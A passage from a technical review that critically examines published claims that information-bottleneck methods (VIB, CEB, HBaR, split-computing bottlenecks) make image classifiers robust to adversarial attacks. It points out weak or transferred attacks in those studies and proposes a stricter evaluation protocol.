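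This casts doubt on Fischer and Alemi's claim that bottlenecks beat adversarial training, because that claim rested on similar attacks. It does not directly refute their L∞ figures, since their attack reduced their own deterministic network's accuracy to 8%. PGD may work on one undefended network and fail on another, but its success on their baseline does not guarantee that it works on their bottleneck models.

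More restarts again lowered the accuracy of the bottleneck models considerably. To get a better estimate, Korshunova and colleagues ran three attacks in sequence:

- AutoPGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD in AutoAttack, on the cross-entropy loss, with 5 restarts of 100 steps
- AutoPGD on the rescaled difference of logits, also with 5 restarts of 100 steps
- MultiTargeted, which aims at the wrong classes one by one, on a margin loss, with 10 restarts of 200 steps.

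An image that withstands all three attacks has faced at least 3,000 gradient steps instead of 20. The deterministic networks fell to 0% accuracy. The accuracy of the CEB models varied widely with the random seed, and the best model, at ρ = 2, kept 15.8%. For comparison, Croce and Hein measured 44.04% under AutoAttack for a network from Mądry and colleagues, though that network had a different architecture and faced a somewhat different set of attacks.

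The 15.8% may overstate how robust CEB models are. Korshunova and colleagues suggest that the differences between seeds may come from poor initialisation and the difficulty of training bottleneck models, and that some may reflect an imperfect attack, since the gradients are unreliable. All three attacks in the sequence depend on gradients. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, would have been a useful check on this model, but the sequence leaves it out. The figure is also the highest among many trained models, so a typical CEB model would do worse.

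Korshunova and colleagues conclude that "information bottlenecks alone are not a strong defense strategy" and that obfuscation probably influenced earlier results. They call their experiments inconclusive on whether bottleneck models are more robust than an undefended deterministic network. On CIFAR-10, some CEB models were significantly better than the baseline even under the strongest attack, but nobody knew how to train such models reliably. They think the idea is worth pursuing, perhaps with a penalty on the curvature of the loss surface or together with adversarial training. They also mention a similar dispute over the β-VAE, where one group reported that a larger β improved robustness and another challenged this using different measures.

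The re-test, a short workshop paper, covers only L∞ attacks and does not include ImageNet. It also used new models, so nobody has shown what the same attacks would do to Fischer and Alemi's 28-layer networks without batch normalisation. It would be surprising if those networks kept their advantage, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

### How later studies tested bottleneck models

Two recent papers again report adversarial robustness for new kinds of bottleneck. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adapts VIB to training data with wrong labels. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (Zha, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a relative of CEB to networks whose neurons communicate through discrete pulses. The table compares their tests with those of Hua and colleagues. An adaptive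 attack is one the evaluator designs for the particular defence.

| Study | Data for the main attack tests | Attacks | L∞ limits | Restarts | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 20-step PGD, AutoAttack | 8/255 | None described for PGD | Deferred to an appendix |
| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors | FGSM | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | None | None described |
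| Zha and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | FGSM, 7-step PGD, 7-step BIM | 4/255, 8/255 | None described | None described |

Hua and colleagues give the only AutoAttack results for VIB among these three studies. On CIFAR-10, VIB kept 22.8% accuracy under PGD and 18.6% under AutoAttack, while the undefended network fell to 0.1% and 0%. Their own method, CausalIB, which adds noise to the features and penalises inconsistent effects of that noise on the prediction, kept 35.9% under PGD and 28.7% under AutoAttack. These AutoAttack scores are of the same order as the 15.8% for CEB, which is some evidence that bottlenecks still give a small gain over no defence.

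But the scores may overstate robustness. The description of the AutoAttack test lists its four component attacks but does not mention averaging over the noise. The PGD attack may also have been weak, because an adversarially trained AlexNet kept 61.2% accuracy under it, well above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for a much larger network after the same number of steps. On MNIST, the AutoAttack perturbation limit was only 8/255, about a tenth of the usual 0.3, and an undefended network kept 56.0% accuracy. VIB's 89.0% in that test is therefore weak evidence of its resistance at the usual limit.

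Hua and colleagues checked CausalIB for gradient obfuscation. They list four signs that it passed, but two of these are the same comparison between FGSM and PGD, and none concerns restarts. They did not discuss the same checks for VIB, which narrowly fails one in their own results. Under FGSM on CIFAR-10, VIB's accuracy was 41.9% against the white-box attack and 39.4% against the black-box attack, although the black-box attacker has less information and should have done worse. However, VIB's accuracy on MNIST fell to chance or below when they raised the perturbation limit to 152/255, or about 0.6, so not every VIB model fails the check at large perturbations.

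We can learn less from the label-noise experiments, because Huang and colleagues attacked the trained models with FGSM only. They used CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators. The results below are for the set in which about 9% of the training labels are wrong. "LaT-IB", their method, uses two encoders to separate information about correct labels from information about wrong ones. "ELR+ and VIB" first corrects the labels with another method and then trains VIB on the corrected labels.

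| Model | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIB | 86.1% | 52.3% | 43.2% | 36.6% |
| ELR+ and VIB | 92.7% | 39.9% | 23.2% | 14.6% |
| LaT-IB | 94.2% | 69.4% | 60.7% | 49.6% |

At ε = 0.2, each colour value may change by 51 of the 255 steps, more than six times the common limit of 8. LaT-IB's 49.6% accuracy there is not far below the 56.1% that an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues kept under FGSM at 8/255. A model without adversarial training is unlikely to be this robust. The attack's single large step probably overshoots smaller perturbations that would have fooled the model. VIB's results are odd in the same way, because its accuracy falls 34 points at ε = 0.05 but only another 16 when the limit is four times as large. Running PGD for a few dozen steps would have been an easy way to test this explanation.

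The attack table also cannot show what the bottleneck contributes, because every model in it has one. Huang and colleagues gave the two-stage models a harder test by attacking the label-correcting network as well and then training VIB on its output. They expect LaT-IB to inherit VIB's robustness in theory and do not cite the 2021 re-test. Their theorem on irrelevant information, like Achille and Soatto's, covers only nuisances that are independent of the label.

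Zha and colleagues also tested iterative attacks. Their networks use artificial neurons that fire a pulse when an internal voltage passes a threshold, and they run for four or eight time steps. The bottleneck loss gives each class a Gaussian with a learned mean and variance, so it is close to CEB. With four time steps, the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were as follows.

| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | BIM |
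|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended spiking network | 92.9% | 8.3% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| FEEL-SNN, an earlier defence | 88.1% | 16.2% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Conditional bottleneck | 89.7% | 37.0% | 26.7% | 26.0% |

BIM is PGD without the random starting point. The bottleneck's advantage is large, and PGD does more damage than FGSM, as expected. However, seven steps is a small number, and spiking networks pose a separate problem for gradient-based attacks. A spiking neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so its true derivative is zero almost everywhere. Training replaces that derivative with a smooth approximation, called a surrogate gradient, and the attacker has to use one too.

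*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacks using the same surrogate gradient as training can be ineffective and make a model seem more secure than it is. Its tests try several surrogates in turn until one succeeds, and they include both versions of AutoPGD and the gradient-free Square Attack. Zha and colleagues mention surrogate gradients but do not describe trying several in this way.

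Their results also vary in ways that are hard to explain. Increasing the number of time steps from four to eight lowered the bottleneck's accuracy under PGD from 26.7% to 16.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but raised it from 12.6% to 21.9% on CIFAR-100 at 4/255. Differences in how well the surrogate guides the attack might account for some of this. Zha and colleagues included ordinary VIB in their tests with random noise but not in the adversarial comparison, so the comparison cannot show that conditioning on the class helps against an attacker. They do not claim that their method outperforms defences based on adversarial training.

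None of these three studies ran AutoAttack on a CEB image classifier. Of the CEB results discussed here, the 15.8% from 2021 comes from the most demanding test.

### A test protocol for bottleneck models

The failures above suggest the following minimum procedure.

1. Train at least five seeds per setting and report the result for each one. Include an undefended network and an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, and attack all of them in the same way.
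2. State whether the deployed model uses the mean code or averages over sampled codes, and attack that version. If it samples, average the gradients over 20 draws at each step, then double the number until accuracy stops falling.
3. Run PGD on both the cross-entropy loss and the difference of logits. Start with 100 steps and 10 restarts, and double each until accuracy stops falling.
4. Run all four parts of AutoAttack, including Square Attack. For a random model, evaluate each candidate image on at least 20 draws before accepting it as adversarial.
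5. Check that PGD does at least as much damage as FGSM, and that direct attacks do at least as much as transferred ones. Then raise the L∞ limit to 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale and check that accuracy falls to chance or below.
6. Attack the code directly. For each wrong class c, use PGD to minimise ½‖f(x + δ) − μ_c‖², where μ_c is the mean code of that class. With respect to the code, the gradient of this loss is f(x + δ) − μ_c, so it stays large when the decoder is overconfident and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. If the encoder itself is flat around the image, use gradient-free attacks and more restarts.
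7. For each image, count the model as correct only if it withstands every attack, and publish the weights so that others can try new ones.

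## Does it matter where in the network the bottleneck sits?

Most of the bottleneck classifiers discussed so far use deep injection, which compresses the image just before the layer that outputs the class scores. Shallow injection replaces the first layers of a network with a small compressing encoder. In the main comparison of the two under attack, deep injection was more robust. However, the attacks probably targeted networks other than the ones tested, so the comparison is weak evidence about placement.

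### Split computing

Shallow injection comes from split computing, in which a phone or camera runs the first part of the network on an image and sends the result to a server that runs the rest. The purpose is to save bandwidth, not to resist attackers.

Furtuanpey, Raith and Dustdar (2023) explain in *FrankenSplit* why a deep bottleneck does not suit this purpose. The device, which is much slower than the server, would have to run nearly the whole network to produce the compressed code. In their measurements, the first stage of ResNet-50 took 8.3 milliseconds on a small board with an AI accelerator. The server needed 0.9 milliseconds for the same stage and 4.0 for the rest of the network. Cutting an ordinary network early doesn't help much either, because the early features of a ResNet take up more space than the image.

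One design puts a small encoder on the device, used only for compression. A decoder on the server expands the code into the features that the network's later layers take as input. Those layers are unchanged, so one encoder can work with several large networks.

### Labels or early features as the target

Both kinds of bottleneck round the code to discrete values and use a learned probability model p to estimate how many bits it takes to send. Szabó (2024), in *Evasion Resilience in Variational Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks*, a thesis at TU Wien, gives the deep version as

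minimise L(y, ŷ) + λ · (−log₂ p(ẑ)),

where L is the classification loss, ŷ the prediction and ẑ the rounded code. The second term is the length of the code in bits. Rounding is deterministic, so the information the code carries about the image equals the entropy of the code, and the average code length is an upper bound on it. The weight λ therefore does the work of β in the VIB loss.

The shallow version has no label term. Let h(x) be the features that the original first layers compute, and g(x) the features that the new encoder and decoder produce in their place. Training then minimises

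d(h(x), g(x)) + λ · (−log₂ p(ẑ)),

where d measures how far apart the two sets of features are. This is head distillation: the original first layers, or head, act as a teacher, and the encoder and decoder learn to imitate them. It requires images but no labels.

What a bottleneck is trained to predict may matter more for robustness than where it sits. Early features still describe most of the image, so a code that has to reproduce them must keep much information that is irrelevant to the label. If it reproduced them perfectly, the new network would make the same prediction as the original on every image, including adversarial ones. A shallow bottleneck trained this way can therefore protect the network only where the reproduction is imperfect, for example because rounding destroys part of the perturbation.

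The bit rates measure how much more information a shallow code keeps than a deep one. Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication*, looked for the lowest rate at which each kind of bottleneck did not harm clean accuracy. They report rates in bits per pixel, which the table converts to bits per image at each data set's native resolution. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

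| Data set | Classes | Bits per image, deep | Bits per image, shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 13 | 65 |
| SVHN | 10 | 9 | 442 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 | 581 |
| ImageNet64 | 1,000 | 47 | 5,191 |

Identifying one of ten equally likely classes takes 3.3 bits, and one of a thousand takes 10, so the deep codes are within a factor of ten of the minimum. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576 bits. The shallow code discards about 98% of that but keeps 18 times as many bits as the deep one.

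### The published comparison

Furutanpey and colleagues compared undefended, shallow and deep versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet64. The shallow encoder had 100,000 to 150,000 parameters and replaced layers that held about 1% of the network's parameters.

The attacks were FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and two that this report has not yet described. The elastic-net attack (EAD) adds a penalty to Carlini–Wagner that concentrates the change in fewer pixels. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) makes large changes to the most influential pixels. The attacks reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by the following numbers of percentage points.

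| Attack | No bottleneck | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 68.6 | 42.9 | 34.1 |
| EAD | 85.1 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 88.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| JSMA | 85.1 | 19.6 | 16.1 |

Adding a bottleneck at either depth seems to help far more than choosing one depth over the other. The deep bottleneck lost less accuracy than the shallow one in 35 of the 36 combinations of network, data set and attack. The exception was ResNet-101 on SVHN under FGSM, where the shallow version lost 40.5 points and the deep one 42.9. The deep bottleneck's codes were most compressed on SVHN, at 9 bits per image, yet ResNet-50 with the deep bottleneck lost more accuracy under FGSM there (45.2 points) than on CIFAR-10.

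Furutanpey and colleagues had predicted the advantage of the deep position for two reasons. First, a long sequence of layers has more opportunities to filter out redundant information, including adversarial noise. Second, a deep bottleneck serves one task, whereas a shallow one has to serve many possible tasks and so keeps details that any single task doesn't need. Their example is three kinds of frog in ImageNet that differ in shape and colour. A classifier can tell them apart without the finer markings of a tree frog, but early features still contain those markings, which gives an attacker more to exploit.

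The second reason is plausible and fits the bit rates. The first is weaker. The data processing inequality implies that later layers cannot gain information about the label, but this doesn't show that they lose the perturbation. In an undefended network, a perturbation too small to see in the pixels grows large enough by the last layers to change the predicted class.

### Attack images made for another network

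Furutanpey and colleagues write that they ran the attacks separately for each model and task. Szabó, a co-author, describes a different procedure in the thesis, which covers the same networks, data sets and attacks. He generated attack images only on the undefended networks and then tested the bottleneck models on the same images, to simulate an attacker who prepares images for an ordinary network but encounters a bottleneck. This is a reasonable black-box test, but it reveals little about how well the bottleneck models would resist an attacker who knows the bottleneck is there.

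The paper probably reports transferred attacks too. Its bit rates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 match the averages over the thesis's three networks, and many of its losses for undefended networks match the thesis's to two decimal places. However, the paper also says that attacks on bottleneck models changed the pixels considerably more, which suggests that the attacks were not transferred.

Transfer would also explain why FGSM, the crudest attack, did the most damage. It takes only one step, yet it reduced the bottleneck models' accuracy by several times as much as Carlini–Wagner did. The two attacks had different perturbation limits; in a direct attack with equal limits, this gap would be a warning sign of gradient obfuscation. Carlini–Wagner searches for the smallest change that makes the network it attacks misclassify an image, so its images lie only just across that network's decision boundary,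 and another network with a slightly different boundary will often classify them correctly. In Szabó's measurements for ResNet-50 on ImageNet64, the average L2 length of the changes was 3.43 for FGSM and 0.17 for Carlini–Wagner. FGSM reduced the deep bottleneck model's accuracy by 32.2 points, and Carlini–Wagner reduced it by 2.6.

Testing this explanation requires a second undefended ResNet trained from a different random start, which the experiment lacks. If that network also withstood most of the Carlini–Wagner images, the robustness could not be credited to the bottleneck. The comparison between positions is also biased, because Szabó built each shallow model on the trained network he had attacked but trained the deep models from scratch. The shallow models therefore resembled the attacked network more closely, so its adversarial examples should have transferred to them more easily.

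Even so, the shallow models often did better in the thesis. The table gives the accuracy of its ResNet-50 models on CIFAR-10 after each attack, with the loss in brackets.

| Attack | No bottleneck | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 75.9% | 84.9% |
| FGSM | 20.4% (68.9) | 51.2% (24.7) | 47.1% (37.8) |
| EAD | 4.1% (85.1) | 71.4% (4.5) | 80.3% (4.6) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.2% (88.0) | 70.5% (5.4) | 78.4% (6.6) |
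| JSMA | 4.1% (85.1) | 58.0% (17.9) | 65.3% (19.6) |

The shallow model lost less accuracy than the deep model under all four attacks, the reverse of the paper's result. But its accuracy on clean images was nine points lower, so the deep model still classified more images correctly under three of the attacks. The paper reports robustness only as percentage points lost, which makes a model that already misclassifies many clean images look more robust than it is.

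The thesis also includes MNIST and Felidae, a set of cat photographs with only 350 test images. Across all five data sets, the shallow model lost less accuracy in 35 of 60 comparisons and the deep model in 24, with one tie. The deep model did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons on ImageNet64 and in none on MNIST. Szabó nevertheless concludes that deep bottlenecks are more robust overall, which his table supports only for ImageNet64. On the three data sets also used in the paper, the deep model did better in 20 of 36 comparisons in the thesis and 35 of 36 in the paper. Neither work explains the difference.

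The two works also disagree about deeper networks. In the paper, the deep bottleneck models lost 10.2 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet64 with ResNet-18, 5.4 with ResNet-50 and 3.0 with ResNet-101. Furutanpey and colleagues took this decline as support for their argument from depth. The thesis gives losses of 2.0, 2.6 and 2.5 points for the same three networks.

Comparison with the thesis makes other oddities in the paper clearer. Some losses exceed the clean accuracy stated for the data set. On CIFAR-10, for example, one loss is 88.9 points, but the stated accuracy is 85.3%. The 85.3% appears to be an average over all nine models, including those with bottlenecks, and the undefended ResNet-50 scored 89.2%. The ImageNet64 figures are harder to reconcile. The paper gives a clean accuracy of 49.4% and a Carlini–Wagner loss of 34.1 points for the undefended ResNet-50, which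 would leave about 15%. An attack with no fixed size limit should reduce an undefended network's accuracy to nearly zero, as in the thesis, where it fell from 42.2% to 0.5%.

Szabó also varied the compression at a fixed position, training deep bottleneck models on Felidae with λ from 0.5 to 1,000. He reports that models with more redundant codes were more vulnerable, but also that accuracy on the attacked images stayed roughly constant until λ reached 1,000, where both it and clean accuracy dropped sharply. If so, using fewer bits did not improve robustness over most of that range.

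Neither work ran PGD with restarts or AutoAttack, so the large gap between the undefended networks and both kinds of bottleneck is mainly evidence about transferred images. The small gap between deep and shallow bottlenecks could come from any of several differences between the models.

### An attack on the encoder itself

In a further experiment, Szabó attacked the bottleneck directly, using a method that Pedro Tabacof and colleagues originally developed for autoencoders. The attack ignores the classifier's output and looks for a small change to one image that makes its code resemble that of a chosen target image. If the codes match, the layers after the bottleneck cannot distinguish the two images. Szabó minimised the KL divergence between the two codes plus a penalty on the length of the change.

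The test used MNIST, with images of the digit 1 as targets. The test set contains 1,135 of these images, so a perfect classifier would predict "1" that many times.

| Network | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, deep | Predictions of "1", undefended | Predictions of "1", deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.6% | 52.3% | 927 | 1,802 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 72.7% | 879 | 1,126 |
| ResNet-101 | 33.2% | 34.7% | 448 | 1,641 |

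The deep ResNet-18 predicted "1" 1,802 times, nearly twice as often as the undefended network. The effect on ResNet-50 was weaker, since it predicted "1" 1,126 times, slightly below the true number of ones. For ResNet-101, the attack damaged both versions about equally, but the undefended network rarely misclassified images as the target class.

Furutanpey and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck gives an attacker a new target. Their experiment only partly supports this. The bottleneck lost its advantage when the attacker targeted it, but the attack images appear to have been made for the bottleneck models, so this time the undefended networks would have faced transferred images. A fair comparison would also attack the undefended networks directly, by matching their internal features to those of a target image.

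Szabó could not get usable results from the same attack on shallow models. He suggests that codes close to low-level features may be less sensitive to it. Shallow codes may also be harder to match, because they hold about 65 bits per MNIST image, compared with only about 13 for deep codes. One failed attack is not enough to decide between these explanations or to show that the shallow models are safe.

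### Noise near the input

One theoretical reason to place the bottleneck early is that the encoder has had less opportunity to amplify the perturbation. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added directly to the pixels, a perturbation of L2 length ε changes the distribution of noisy images by a KL divergence of exactly ε²/(2σ²), whatever the network's weights. With σ = 0.45 and ε = 0.5, this is 0.62 nats. Noise added after a learned encoder, as in CEB, sets no limit that holds for all weights. The protection from pixel noise is modest, though, because an L∞ limit of 0.1 on a 28 × 28 image allows a perturbation of L2 length 2.8, which raises the divergence to 19 nats.

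Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested noise at different depths. Their models have no penalty on information, so they are not information bottlenecks, but noise also limits how much a layer can pass on. They used a small network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained on Fashion-MNIST. The procedure had four steps:

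1. Train the network normally.
2. Attack the training images and record how the activations at one layer shift. Compute the covariance of these shifts.
3. Add Gaussian noise to that layer, either with the full covariance, with only its diagonal (a different variance for each unit but no correlations), or with the same variance everywhere. Scale the noise so that its average variance per unit is the same in each case.
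4. Freeze all layers up to and including the noisy one, and retrain the later layers on clean images for ten epochs.

The best layer for the bottleneck was always one of the three convolutional layers. Under AutoPGD at ε = 0.10, with an average noise variance of 2 per unit, the first two layers gave these accuracies.

| Noisy layer | Full covariance | Diagonal | Same variance everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
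| First convolutional | 49% | 56% | 50% |
| Second convolutional | 54% | 37% | 26% |

In the second layer, the full covariance made a large difference. It puts most of the noise in the directions in which attacks move the activations, so the retrained layers learn to ignore those directions. In the first layer, the shape of the noise mattered less, and the diagonal version did best.

The attacks were more demanding than those in the Vienna experiments, and the results followed the expected pattern. With full-covariance noise in the second layer and ε = 0.16, accuracy was 50% under the single-step attack, 35% under PGD, 33% under AutoPGD and 75% under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. If the model's gradients had been badly misleading, Square Attack might have lowered accuracy more than the others did. However, Preble and colleagues don't describe averaging the gradients over many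 noise samples, so the true robust accuracy could be lower.

The design also favours early layers for reasons that have little to do with where noise works best. The network has less chance to adapt to noise in later layers, because noise in the first layer leaves five layers to retrain and noise in the fifth leaves only one. A convolutional layer also usually has many more units than a late fully connected layer, and subsequent layers can average the noise across them, so the same variance per unit can remove less information. If 100 units carry the same signal, each with independent noise of variance 2, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.45 for ten units.

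Preble and colleagues found that adversarial training worked better still, with 74% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.10, compared with 57% for noise in the second layer. Adding ordinary Gaussian noise to the input images generally protected better than their method against weak and medium attacks, but worse against strong ones.

These results do not contradict the case for deep injection, because the mechanisms differ. Early noise hides small changes before the network can amplify them, while a penalty trained on labels removes information the classification does not need. None of these studies tested position alone, which would require using the same label-based loss and the same number of bits at every layer, retraining the whole network each time and attacking every finished model directly.

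### An autoencoder that shares the encoder

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Adversarial Examples via DNN Bottleneck Reinforcement*, acted on the early layers through the training loss alone. During training, they attached a decoder that reconstructs the image from the classifier's internal features. The first layers of the classifier therefore served two purposes at once, and the total loss was the sum of a classification loss and a reconstruction loss:

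L_cls + ‖Ĩ⁰ − I⁰‖² + λ Σₘ ‖Ĩᵐ − Iᵐ‖².

I⁰ is the original image, and I¹, I² and so on are smaller versions with more of the fine detail filtered out. Ĩ marks the decoder's reconstructions, and λ was 0.01. Adversarial perturbations tend to consist of fine detail, so Liu and colleagues expected training on the blurred targets to make the encoder drop the perturbations. They discarded the decoder after training, so the classifier kept its original structure and speed.

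Despite its name, the scheme is close to the opposite of an information bottleneck. Its reconstruction loss trains the features to keep information about the image, and no term in the total loss penalises keeping it. Any compression comes from the limited size of the features.

Liu and colleagues varied how many of ResNet-18's four blocks the classifier shared with the autoencoder. Sharing more blocks extended the reconstruction loss further into the network, but this made little difference, at least on MNIST. Accuracy there under FGSM rose from 84.8% with one shared block to 86.8% with four. Under BIM, an iterative attack, it was 53.1% with one block, 50.5% with two and 55.4% with four. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, three shared blocks worked best.

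On CIFAR-10, the defended ResNet-18 had 93.2% accuracy on clean images, compared with 93.8% for the undefended network. Its accuracy was 64.6% under FGSM (compared with 38.4% undefended), 16.8% under BIM (compared with 0%) and 89.8% under Carlini–Wagner (compared with 0%).

That last figure is hard to believe for a direct attack, since Carlini–Wagner may keep enlarging the change until it succeeds. The same paper compares its method on MNIST with ComDefend, an earlier defence that cleans each image with an autoencoder before classifying it. Under Carlini–Wagner, ComDefend scored 98.9% when the attacker did not know about the autoencoder and 0% when the attacker did. Liu and colleagues' own method scored 99.1%, and a network trained only on FGSM examples scored 99.0%. They describe their tests as white-box, but these scores look much more like those of a defence facing images made for another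 network.

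## Can information be limited by the training loss alone, and does that add to adversarial training?

VIB and CEB add noise to a layer because mutual information cannot be used to guide the training of a network without noise. Other methods keep every layer deterministic and penalise a different measure of how strongly a layer's output depends on the image. Such a penalty is easy to train with, but it gives little protection by itself, and in one re-test under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was zero. In the most direct comparison on CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.05 to 1.5 percentage points.

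### Measuring dependence with kernels

The usual substitute for mutual information is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005. It is high when similar images also have similar codes. A kernel k(a, b) measures how similar two images or two codes are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), equals 1 when a and b are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ.

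If (X′, Z′) is a second image and its code, drawn independently of the first, the definition is

HSIC(X,Z) = E[k(X,X′) k(Z,Z′)] + E[k(X,X′)] E[k(Z,Z′)] − 2 E[ E_X′[k(X,X′)] · E_Z′[k(Z,Z′)] ].

The three terms cancel when X and Z are independent. With a Gaussian kernel, this is the only case in which HSIC is zero.

Training needs an estimate from a batch of n images, which takes three steps:

1. Compute the kernel for every pair of images and store the values in an n × n matrix K_X. Do the same for the codes to get K_Z.
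2. Centre both matrices. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole matrix.
3. Multiply the centred matrices entry by entry, add up the products and divide by (n − 1)².

In papers, this appears as (n − 1)⁻² tr(K_X H K_Z H), where tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and H is the centring matrix (the identity matrix with 1/n subtracted from every entry).

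For example, a batch might contain four photographs, showing a truck on grass, a truck on a road, a frog on grass and a frog on a road, and the kernel might be so narrow that it gives 1 for identical inputs and 0 for all others. If the code records only the class, K_Z has a 1 for each pair of photographs from the same class. After centring, these entries become 0.5 and the rest become −0.5. The matrix for the labels is the same, so all 16 products are 0.25 and HSIC(Y,Z) = 4/9 ≈ 0.44. If the code records only the background, half the products are 0.25 and half are −0.25, so HSIC(Y,Z) is zero.

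| What the code records | HSIC(X,Z) | HSIC(Y,Z) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| The class only | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| The background only | 0.22 | 0 |
| Nothing (one code for all images) | 0 | 0 |

A loss that penalises the first column and rewards the second favours the class code over a copy of the image.

HSIC stays finite in a network without noise because the Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1. It also changes smoothly as codes move closer together or further apart, so gradient descent can reduce it. Because HSIC depends on distance, it avoids one of Amjad and Geiger's objections to mutual information, which is that mutual information stays the same however a one-to-one transformation rearranges the codes.

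But HSIC is still an average, and the batch estimate only compares training images with one another. An L∞ perturbation of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74, and two different photographs are usually much further apart. A low HSIC is therefore weak evidence of how the code behaves in the small region that an attacker can reach.

### The HSIC bottleneck as a regulariser

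Ma, Lewis and Kleijn first used HSIC for a bottleneck as a way to train networks one layer at a time, without backpropagation, and measured only clean accuracy. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, instead added the HSIC terms to an ordinary training loss. Their method, HBaR (HSIC bottleneck as regulariser), minimises

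L + λ_x Σⱼ HSIC(X,Zⱼ) − λ_y Σⱼ HSIC(Y,Zⱼ),

where L is the cross-entropy, Zⱼ is the output of layer j and the sums run over all layers. The weight λ_x sets the pressure to compress, and λ_y rewards dependence on the label. For CIFAR-10 they used λ_x = 0.006 and λ_y = 0.05.

For a batch of 100 images, the penalty needs a 100 × 100 kernel matrix for each layer, which takes little time to compute compared with running the network. To combine HBaR with adversarial training, one computes L on adversarial examples but still computes the HSIC terms on the clean images.

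Wang and colleagues also prove that a low HSIC(X,Z) limits how far a perturbation can move the output. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The network has a single output, as in a classifier with two classes.
- The network, and the part of it after Z, are continuous and bounded functions.
- The kernels are universal, meaning that the functions they generate can approximate any such network as closely as desired, and those functions share a common bound.
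- The pixels of X are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance σ².

Under these assumptions, for every perturbation δ that changes each pixel by at most r,

E|h(X + δ) − h(X)| ≤ C · (r d_X/σ) · HSIC(X,Z) + o(r),

where h is the network's output, d_X is the number of pixel values and o(r) stands for terms that vanish faster than r. C collects the bounds on the functions and a factor that grows slowly as r shrinks.

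This is a more direct link to perturbations than anything in the VIB or CEB papers, but it is weaker than it looks. Pixels in photographs are neither Gaussian nor independent, and for CIFAR-10 the factor d_X is 3,072. More importantly, the inequality fixes δ first and then averages over images, so it covers only an attacker who adds the same pattern to every image. If each image has its own damaging direction, any one pattern harms few images and the average stays small, yet an attacker who chooses a new direction for each image, as PGD does, could fool the network every time.

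A companion theorem shows that HSIC(X,Z) also limits the variance of the network's output. This explains why the penalty needs the label term, because an output with no variance is the same for every image. A classifier that outputs 0 for one class and 1 for the other has a variance of 0.25 when the classes are equally common, so HSIC(X,Z) has to stay above some minimum for the classifier to work.

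### HBaR without adversarial examples

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the loss one at a time and tested each version on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The attack was PGD with 20 steps at 8/255, and the HSIC values are for the last hidden layer.

| Training loss | HSIC(X,Z) | HSIC(Y,Z) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 3.45 | 4.76 | 95.3% | 8.6% |
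| With the input penalty only | 0 | 0 | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| With the label reward only | 43.71 | 8.93 | 95.5% | 1.9% |
| With both (HBaR) | 6.07 | 8.30 | 95.4% | 34.9% |

Both terms are necessary. With the input penalty alone, the network collapses to a constant guess, and with the label reward alone, it becomes less robust than the undefended network. But the first column fits badly with the idea that less dependence on the input means more robustness, because the undefended network has a lower HSIC(X,Z) than the HBaR network yet is far easier to fool. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of how much the label term matters. It also means one cannot predict a network's robustness from how little its last layer depends on the image.

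The results on MNIST are poor. HBaR kept 8.3% accuracy under 40 PGD steps at the usual perturbation limit of 0.3. The undefended network scored zero, but guessing would give 10%. Wang and colleagues call the gain from clean training "modest".

The 34.9% on CIFAR-10 probably reflects a weak attack. An undefended ResNet-18 should score close to zero at 8/255, so the 8.6% in the first row suggests that PGD was missing adversarial examples on that network too. Kuang, Liu and colleagues later ran AutoAttack on HBaR and CEB models trained without adversarial examples, and report zero robust accuracy for both in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation*. The best CEB model of Korshunova and colleagues had kept 15.8%, but in a test that did not include Square Attack. Kuang and colleagues give few details of their re-test, such as the compression settings, so careful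 tuning might still give a better result, but there is now little reason to expect one.

### HBaR on top of adversarial training

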